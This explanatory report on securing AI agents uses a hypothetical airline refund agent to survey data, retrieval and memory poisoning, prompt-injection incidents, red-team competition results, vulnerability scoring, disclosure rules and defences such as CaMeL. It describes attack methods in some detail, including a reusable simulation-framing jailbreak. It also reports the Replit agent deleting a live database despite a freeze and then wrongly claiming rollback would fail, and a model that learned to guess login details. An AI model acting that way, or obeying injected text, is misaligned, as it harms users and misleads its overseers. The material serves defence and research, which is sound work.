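An attacker can also act long before developers deploy the agent. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and anyone can publish a web page. By planting enough pages, an attacker can make a model behave differently when its input contains a rare trigger phrase. The model works normally without the phrase, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

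Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. This held for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so adding clean text gave little protection. Teaching an agent to pay a fraudster could take more documents than teaching it to produce gibberish. The airline has no practical way to check what its supplier's model learned from.

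Poisoned retrieval takes effect sooner because it needs no training. The attacker adds false material to the collection the agent searches while it works. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025), who placed five false texts for each targeted question in a database of millions of texts. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. A large collection offers little protection because the search software picks out the few texts that best match the question. If the refund agent searched travel forums as well as the airline's fare rules, a fraudster could post an invented refund rule and wait for the agent to find it.

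Poisoned memory lasts longer than a single conversation. The refund agent saves notes about customers, and a false note that a customer has been "approved for manual refunds" would return each time that customer wrote in. An attacker may not need access to the memory store to plant such a note. Pan and colleagues also cite Dong and colleagues (2025), who planted false records just by sending queries to an agent.

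The security company Radware found a way to combine memory poisoning with prompt injection in ChatGPT. Hidden text in an email or file could make ChatGPT store a malicious command in its memory, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025. After such an attack on the refund agent, staff would have to find and delete both the stored command and the message that created it.

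### Compromised parts and ordinary bugs

The airline builds its agent partly from other companies' software, so the agent also inherits that software's weaknesses. Some of the agent's tools may run on tool servers, which are outside programs that an agent can call for data or actions. The model reads every reply from a tool server, so anyone who controls the server can inject text each time.

Prompt injection can also come from legitimate suppliers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company had been sending prompts to AI agents to ask for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as an anti-abuse measure and said in December 2026 that it would stop sending them.

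A weakness in a widely used component can affect everyone who depends on it. In August 2026, Novee Security presented five flaws in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies had already fixed all five. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026), the flaws were in the software around the models, not in the models. The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10. It could have let an attacker steal an access token, use the token to alter Gemini CLI's main code repository, and pass malicious code to the organisations that use the product.

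OpenAI's Codex had an ordinary bug in the rule that decides which files are read-only. The bug let an attacker rewrite a file of standing instructions that Codex follows in all its work, so a single injection could become permanent.

Some attacks work without deceiving the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. The extension did not check that the click came from a person, so another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's emails, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

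### How these holes differ from ordinary bugs

The developers of Codex could find and rewrite the faulty rule about read-only files, but when the refund agent follows an injected instruction, the airline's engineers have no corresponding line to correct. The behaviour comes from billions of parameters, and the agent needs the same ability to follow written requests in order to help honest customers. The airline can rewrite its instructions to the agent, retrain or replace the model, or restrict the tools, but its engineers can verify only the tool restrictions by reading code.

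Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats an agent's inconsistency between identical runs as a security problem even when nobody is attacking. When engineers investigate an attack, this inconsistency makes it harder to confirm both the hole and the repair. If an injected message works once in 50 tries, a tester who tries it ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. After a repair, the tester needs about 150 clean tries, by the rule of three, to show that it made a difference. An ordinary bug with a reproducible trigger may need only one try before the repair and one after.

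A fix that stops a reported attack may fail against the next one. Ye and colleagues distinguish models that resist an injection by correctly identifying the source of the text from models that have only memorised a common attack. They argue that current defences rely largely on memorisation, which is likely to fail against unfamiliar attacks.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which more training examples produced a weaker defence. Researchers used two automated attack tools on the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on three kinds of attack that neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11 of 40. With so few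 tasks, the gap could be due to chance, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern.

The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. Their system rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time, and the agent completed slightly more of its normal tasks than before. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10 percent of the 40 hardest tasks.

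## Finding, rating and reporting security holes

An airline can pay people to try to take over its AI refund agent, to learn how easily a fraudster could do it. This is red teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The airline then has to decide how serious each hole they find is, who should hear about it and how quickly someone must fix it.

### Red teaming as measurement

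Some red teams only collect examples of failures. To get a figure that the airline can compare between models, the testers choose the attacker's goal, access and number of attempts in advance, and report how often the attacks succeed. For the refund agent, the goal might be to get a refund sent to any card other than the one used for the purchase. The attacker could be given one customer account and a thousand messages, to match the airline's claim about reliability under attack. A goal like "make the agent misbehave" is too vague, because one tester would count a rude reply and another would count only stolen money.

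*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with such rules. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a file. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to cause. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to get the agent to hide that action from the user in its final reply. Software checked the agent's tool calls, and a separate judge scored the reply.

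The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attempts succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against agents that used tools for jobs such as shopping and finance, the type most like the refund agent, and 2.5 percent of the time against coding agents.

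Real attackers usually know less about an agent than these participants did, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates they measured as an upper bound for single-message attacks. The competition did not cover attacks spread over several messages, which any customer chatting with the refund agent could attempt.

### Success over many attempts

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the attacker's chance of at least one success in k tries is pass@k:

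1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 1 percent chance per attempt becomes 10 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after a hundred.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test with strong attacks, which the formula does not fit:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
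| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The most likely reason is that scenarios, like ordinary tasks, differ in difficulty, so extra attempts soon break the easy ones but rarely break the rest. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, an automated attacker succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario, those five successes would have been spread across about four scenarios.

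Attackers' learning has the opposite effect. Against several models in the competition, successes came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and were reusing it. The airline can also cut an attack short by blocking accounts. It should therefore measure how often attacks succeed within the number of attempts it would allow, instead of calculating this from a single-attempt rate.

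### Results from 2026

AI companies publish many of their red-team results in system cards, which describe how a model was tested and come out when it is released. Anthropic's card from September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. The safeguards in the table below are probes that inspect what tools return before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second filter blocks dangerous actions.

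| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
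| Computer use through the screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

The two coding attackers are versions of the same Gray Swan program, and the stronger one trained for longer on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without the probes, the success rate was 2.7 percent for the weaker version and 90.9 percent for the stronger one, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. Both versions practised on the scenarios used in the test, which real attackers can rarely do, so Anthropic treats the higher figures as a stress test.

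Most of Fable 5.1's failures in coding came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a filter suspects that a request could help with a cyberattack. The stronger attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but succeeded in roughly nine out of ten that went to Opus 4.8. The comparison is not quite fair, because the filter may have sent the more aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8. Still, a safeguard against misuse seems to have made the agent easier to hijack, so the airline should test the whole product, including any fallback model.

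On the competition attacks, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 percent within 15 attempts. Most others scored between 24 and 53 percent. These figures change with the test. Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent on the July version and 4.8 percent in September, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

OpenAI reports its results differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says that an August update gave GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05 percent when the attack came from the user and 3.77 percent when it was hidden in material that a tool supplied. Those rates are averages over attempts in OpenAI's own tests. On the July version of Gray Swan's test, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0 percent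 of the time. VentureBeat points out that Meta's published figures measure its separate filters, not a model. The airline can therefore compare models only on a test that is run the same way for all of them.

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt.

Test results also depend on which attacks are used. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, between 44 and 81 percent of the time depending on the model, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If the airline tested a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones, a good result would be little evidence that the model was secure.

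### Scoring a hole

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security hole from 0 to 10, based on a description of the hole. Scores of 9.0 or more are critical, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, uses version 4.0 to score an attack on a company's agent that faces the internet and can write and run code. The attacker gives the agent malicious instructions through its user interface, and the agent infects the company's internal systems.

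| Input | Value | Meaning in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can work from anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker has no special defences to get around |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack does not depend on unusual conditions |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker does not have to log in |
| User interaction | Active | A user has to take a deliberate step |
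| Harm to the agent's own system | High for confidentiality, integrity and availability | The attacker can read, change or shut down everything on it |
| Harm to connected systems | High for all three | The agent can reach the company's development tools |

These values give a score of 9.4.

Several inputs fit model behaviour poorly. "User interaction" refers to a person other than the attacker, but in this scenario the attacker instructs the agent directly. Changing the value to "none" would raise the score to 10.0. "Attack complexity" can only be low or high, so it is unclear how to rate an injection that works once in 50 tries. The harm ratings depend on what the agent can access. An injection that can empty the airline's refund account may do almost no harm when the same model runs in a chat window without tools, so the model itself can't be given a single meaningful score.

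OWASP has proposed an addition to CVSS for AI agents. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. The formula is

score = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, use of context, variability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents and self-modification. T is 1 if attackers already use the hole, 0.97 if someone has a working demonstration and 0.5 if the hole is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The coding agent has an F of 9 and no protections, so its score rises from 9.4 to 9.9.

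Suppose an injection hole in the refund agent has a CVSS score of 6.0. The agent pays refunds on its own, takes orders in ordinary language and remembers customers, which adds 3 to F. Partial ratings for tools, context, variability and opacity add another 2. With a working demonstration and weak protections, the score is

6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.9

If a clerk must approve every refund, the autonomy rating drops to 0 and the score to 7.6, which is still high. If the assessor also counts the clerk as a partial protection, the score drops to 6.3, which is medium. Counting the clerk as a protection therefore lowers the score far more than the change in autonomy does, although both ratings describe the same clerk.

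OWASP warns that the scores are ranks, so users should not average them or interpret a difference between two scores in the same band. Wheeler's objection to risk priority numbers also applies here, since the formula adds and multiplies ratings whose spacing nobody has measured. OWASP also calls the figure of 0.67 provisional. The method is more useful for choosing a remedy. If a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 scores 7.1 under OWASP's method, most of the danger comes from what the agent is allowed to do, and OWASP advises restricting the agent before patching the flaw.

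### What counts as a vulnerability

People generally agree that a bug in a product can be a vulnerability, as with EchoLeak, which had a vendor, an affected product and a fix. They disagree about whether the term also covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and unwanted tendencies that appear without an attacker.

In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim, arguing that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. By that standard, a jailbreak has to give someone a real ability to do harm. A researcher could reply that getting past the model's rules at all shows a weakness, and that the next person may ask for something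 more harmful.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

A model's tendencies are harder to classify. Anthropic found that some of its training exercises had accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login details, and that related cheating spread to exercises the model had not trained on. No outsider had caused this. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry for the open model gpt-oss-20b that consists of a test result in which the model resisted 253 of 256 attempts to hijack it with long prompts. The result can help someone choose a model, but it does not identify a fault that an engineer could repair.

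Avižienis and colleagues' definition provides a reasonable test for whether a weakness is a vulnerability, based on whether an outsider can use it to cause harm. A habit of guessing passwords is a reliability problem, but it is also a security hole if a fraudster can trigger it with a message. Counting every failed prompt as a vulnerability would make the serious ones hard to find. Counting only faulty code would often exclude prompt injection, which can cost the airline just as much.

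### From finder to fix

Suppose the airline bought its refund tool from a supplier, and a researcher discovers that hidden text in an attachment can make the tool pay a new card. In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the vendor agree to keep the details private until a fix is ready:

1. The researcher reports the hole to the supplier, with the exact text, the versions of the model and tool, and the number of tries and successes.
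2. The supplier reproduces the attack, rates it and looks for the cause.
3. An authorised organisation, which may be the supplier itself, assigns a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the hole by the same name.
4. The supplier releases a fix, and the airline installs it and repeats the attack.
5. The supplier and the researcher publish the details.

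The supplier needs to know how many times an attack was tried, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that the model can resist it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, some of the attacks failed.

Publication is also riskier when an attack works on many models. In one template from the competition, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A researcher who warned only one company would leave the others exposed, and publishing the text would make it available to fraudsters. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the US. They published only 95 attacks, which had all worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed model.

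A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security holes. The competition worked similarly, with a prize pool of 40,000 dollars, or less than five dollars per successful attack. A bounty for the refund agent would need clear rules for what earns a payment. If the airline pays for any prompt that makes the agent break a rule, it may get thousands of reworded versions of one trick. It could instead pay for each new technique that moves money or reveals another customer's data at a stated success rate.

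Researchers may also hesitate to report what they find, because testing a company's AI without permission can break its terms of use and may lead to a lawsuit or a closed account. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports and a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. It also called for reporting programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, not just security bugs, and for a way to pass reports to every company affected. The transferable attacks in the competition support that last proposal. But a safe harbour from one company would not protect a researcher against others, so someone testing the refund agent might need permission from the airline, the tool's supplier and the model's developer.

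### The EU's duty to report

In the European Union, some of this reporting is now compulsory. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Act as a move from mainly voluntary sharing to legal duties. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

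Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that organisations supporting open-source software have the same duty to the extent that they help develop such products. Each report goes through one online platform to a national response team and ENISA at the same time.

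According to *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send the main notification. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. National teams normally share the reports with their counterparts in other countries, but the European Commission says they may delay this on security grounds in exceptional cases.

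The 24-hour reporting period would start once the supplier learned that fraudsters were using the hole in the refund tool. The researcher's report would not start it if nobody had yet used the hole. Whoever sells the software must report, so an airline that only runs the agent on its website would probably rely on the supplier to do so. The airline would still need to tell the supplier promptly, because the supplier may not see the airline's stolen refunds.

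The deadlines are hard to apply to prompt injection. A supplier can state when it has corrected a faulty permission check, but retraining a model may only make the attack succeed less often, and the supplier would have to decide whether that counts as a fix.

### When AI finds the holes

AI models now find holes in ordinary software quickly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. One security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

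The lead over other models may be smaller than this suggests. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other tests of this ability. A test on published holes also cannot fully measure how well a model finds unknown ones. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, has evidence from real use. Its engineer Brian Grinstead says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 in their respective scans.

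Every finding creates work for people. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, advises organisations not to start AI scanning unless they can also filter out false alarms, rank what remains and fix whole classes of flaws instead of single cases. If a supplier can repair 20 holes a week and a new model raises the number it finds each week from 20 to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 260 after three months, even though the software is no worse.

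Attackers can use the same models. New Zealand's NCSC warns that AI lets attackers exploit published holes sooner after they are discovered, which leaves less time to patch, and advises organisations to assume that someone will get in. Models are also getting better at writing working attacks, which is harder than finding flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark that includes some tasks with no solution, and that scores on another benchmark, ExploitBench, are close to the ceiling.

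The strain may ease for well-maintained software. Grinstead says each round of scanning has left Firefox with fewer and subtler bugs. Products without a team to repair them will not improve that way, and the airline may depend on several. The airline can ask its suppliers how fast they fix reported holes, and install urgent updates within hours or days instead of waiting for a monthly maintenance window.

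Scanning code can help the airline find a refund tool that never checks who owns a booking, but the airline still needs its red team to find the wording that makes the model call that tool, which a scan will not find.

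## Limiting the damage a failing or hijacked system can do

Tests will not find every weakness in the refund agent, so the airline also has to limit what the agent can do when it makes a mistake or follows a fraudster's instructions. Limits built into the software around the model are more dependable than instructions to the model, because a customer's message cannot override them.

### The Replit deletion

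In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software for users. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval.

The freeze was an instruction to the agent not to change anything, but the agent evidently still had enough access to delete the database. It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function would not work in this case. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, so the agent was unreliable both in following instructions and in reporting the damage.

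Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development databases from live ones. An agent confined to a development copy may still ignore an instruction, but it can't reach the live data. Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, calls instructions alone "a weak defense". If the airline writes "never refund more than 500 euros" in the model's instructions, the agent will probably make few larger refunds, but it can't make any if the refund tool rejects amounts above 500 euros.

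### Permission limits on the refund agent

Under least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its current task needs. When a customer asks about baggage, the agent has no refund tool. When a customer chooses "refund" from a menu, the agent can open only that customer's bookings. Ordinary software has to set these permissions from the menu choice and the customer's login, because if the model set them, a fraudster who hijacked it would control them too. Permissions can also grow unnoticed. OpenAI warns that after an update, a connection that could only read data may be able to change it, and advises companies to block new actions until someone has reviewed them.

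Credentials are digital keys that give an agent access to a tool. A thief who stole a permanent key to the booking system could use it for months. The airline can instead issue a key for each conversation that opens only one customer's bookings and expires after 15 minutes. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the text the model reads, so that the model can't reveal them. A fraudster who hijacks the agent before its key expires can still use that key.

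Isolation prevents the agent's computer from reaching anything the job doesn't require. The refund agent doesn't need access to the payroll system, and it can read a separate copy of the fare rules instead of the live one. Each conversation should also run separately, so that text from one customer's conversation can't affect the next customer's. The agent's memory store weakens this separation because it carries notes from one conversation into later ones.

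A list of allowed destinations limits where the agent can send data. For the refund agent, the list might contain the booking system, the payment service and the customer's chat window. The airline also has to check what data each approved destination can pass on, since the EchoLeak attack got data out of Microsoft's Copilot through an approved Microsoft service.

Spending caps limit the total loss. Suppose the airline normally refunds 30,000 euros a day and sets a daily cap of 45,000. A fraudster who starts just after midnight could take at most 45,000 euros that day, and an hourly cap would reduce that further. During a snowstorm, however, legitimate refunds might reach the cap by mid-morning. The tool should then hold further refunds for a clerk instead of refusing them.

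An action gate enforces several of these limits in one place. It compares each proposed refund with the airline's records and blocks the refund if the booking, amount or card is wrong. The gate should run as a separate program whose rules the agent has no permission to edit. OpenAI recommends placing controls close to the effect they limit, which for payments means at the payment system. If the gate is part of the agent's software, a fraudster who finds another route to the refund tool can bypass the gate.

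OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. With the gate in place, that might be one refund of 500 euros to the original card, rather than every refund the tool can pay before someone notices.

### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Checking each action separately can miss attacks that combine several permitted actions. The refund agent may need to read passport details to confirm a passenger's identity, and it may need to email a hotel about a stranded passenger. A fraudster who hijacks it could use both permissions to email passport details to an outside address.

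*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gate that records what an agent has done in a session. An airline using the gate lists banned combinations of action types, and the gate blocks any action that would complete one. The gate also checks whether each action fits the task the user declared at the start. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent gets only the permissions that both its own role and the first agent allow, and the banned combinations from both apply. This narrowing matters because, in experiments cited by Pan and colleagues, agents in some hierarchies violated their authorisation more often as they passed work down through more levels.

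Muruaga tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks that includes prompt injections. The test did not depend on whether a model resisted the injection. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call itself, as if the model were fully hijacked. Across 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, the results were:

| Attack | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
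|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting files, emails or users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks got through the gate. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's real task, so the gate could not distinguish the two. The other four succeeded because the list of banned action pairs did not include reading followed by deleting. On another benchmark, the gate blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9 percent succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list.

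Even with the full list, that benchmark's 510 attacks needing only one harmful action succeeded 60.4 percent of the time. This gate checks the type of action, and a theft through the refund agent can be the same type of action as its ordinary work. Telling the two apart requires checking the booking, amount and card, so the airline needs both kinds of check.

The gate also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, by 13.9 percentage points when it blocked every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. On the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8 to 50.0 percent without approvals and to 58.8 percent with them. An attacker can also split an attack across sessions, because the gate starts each session with an empty record.

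### CaMeL

Security researchers have also tried to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two language models for this. A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads it and has no tools.

This is not enough to stop the fraudulent cancellation notice, whose hidden text gives a different card for the refund. The quarantined model can't issue a refund, but it can return the fraudster's card number when the system queries it for the card number. The privileged model's plan then sends the correct refund to the fraudster's card. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system closes this gap by recording where each piece of data came from, as Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

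If a customer asked for a refund and attached the notice, CaMeL would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the customer's request but not the attachment. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to open the notice, find the booking number and card, calculate the amount and pay the refund.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
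3. When the program needs the card number, the interpreter gives the notice to the quarantined model, which must return a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from the notice inherits the notice's label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels. The refund policy accepts card numbers only from the booking system, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks a person to approve it.

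The hidden text can't add a step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the notice. It can change a value, but the label prevents the refund tool from using it.

CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it can miss a plan whose steps are in the wrong order. For example, an agent might pay a refund before cancelling the ticket, and the customer could still fly. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) added a check of the whole program before it starts. They tested it on seven unsafe plans for a security-monitoring agent, most of which they had designed so that CaMeL would miss them. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, while the new check caught all seven before the agent had called any tools, so there was nothing to reverse.

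### CaMeL's scores and what they cost

CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but estimates of how many tasks it completes vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the original result as 67 percent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports its own run of CaMeL on the whole benchmark, comparing it with a competing design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also ran CaMeL, testing it on the banking tasks with its policies switched off and then on.

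| Source | Conditions | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam and Miller | Original result | 67% | Not given |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 | Not tested |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL's released code, with an adapter | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking, policies off, two models | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking, policies on, two models | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |

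Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to security. CaMeL did not complete 48 tasks in the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 22 of those failed because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably finish some of them.

In the comparison by Garby and colleagues, switching the policies on stopped the few attacks that had succeeded, but almost halved the number of completed tasks. Separating the two models had already defeated most attacks, because in 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never have included. The airline should still keep the policies on, because an attack that only changes the card number on a genuine refund needs no extra action.

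The loss of usefulness is greater when an agent can't plan its work in advance. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models are old, but CaMeL writes its program before the agent has read anything, so it is poorly suited to work that depends on what the agent reads.

The refund agent does a narrower range of work, so the airline's programmers could write plans for common requests themselves. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes research on designs that similarly protect an agent by preventing it from doing arbitrary tasks. That restriction seems acceptable for an agent that handles refunds, as long as unusual cases go to a clerk.

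Less rigid designs complete more tasks. Of the same 97 tasks, SecureClaw's own system finished 59 and CaMeL finished 29, although CaMeL had the lowest rate of successful attacks. *ATrust* (2026) describes a system that starts by trusting little and gradually accepts the outside information a task requires. Attacks on it succeeded between 0.18 and 4.48 percent of the time, and in eight of ten settings it completed more tasks under attack than an undefended agent did.

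Those figures come from the designers' own tests, and attackers who adapt may do better. The benchmark in *AutoDojo* (2026) searches for new injections against each defence, and it broke several that had looked strong against fixed attacks. The search generally worked better against defences that relied on a model's judgement while the agent was running. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

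### Objections to CaMeL

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL treats the user's request as honest. That suits a personal assistant better than an airline's system, where the user may be a fraudster. A message asking for a refund on a stranger's booking would reach the privileged model as a trusted request. The airline would have to label the customer's message as untrusted for everything except that customer's own bookings.

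False data can also influence which part of a legitimate plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. Suppose the plan pays a full refund if the notice says the flight was cancelled and a partial refund otherwise. A forged notice then leads to a full refund without adding a step or changing the card. The airline can prevent this by having the plan look up cancellations in its own flight records. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. With the adapted system, the agents kept at most 57 percent of their performance.

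Garby and colleagues found leaks in the labelling itself. Suppose a program begins with a public value, "rich = yes", and changes it to "no" if a customer's secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the value doesn't change, so the interpreter doesn't mark it as secret, even though "yes" now reveals that the balance is high. They also found that an attacker could make the program retry and learn a secret bit by bit from whether the policy blocked each attempt.

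They therefore built a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that its labels don't leak in this way. Their banking agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. It does better partly because a plan can explicitly accept a particular piece of untrusted data. Both successful attacks exploited this. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

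Recording where data came from cannot solve that problem, because the user asked the agent to follow the file's instructions. The refund agent has a similar problem when it accepts a doctor's letter as grounds for a refund.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a company can apply before it builds anything. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

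- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The refund agent has all three because it reads customers' messages, opens their bookings and pays out money.

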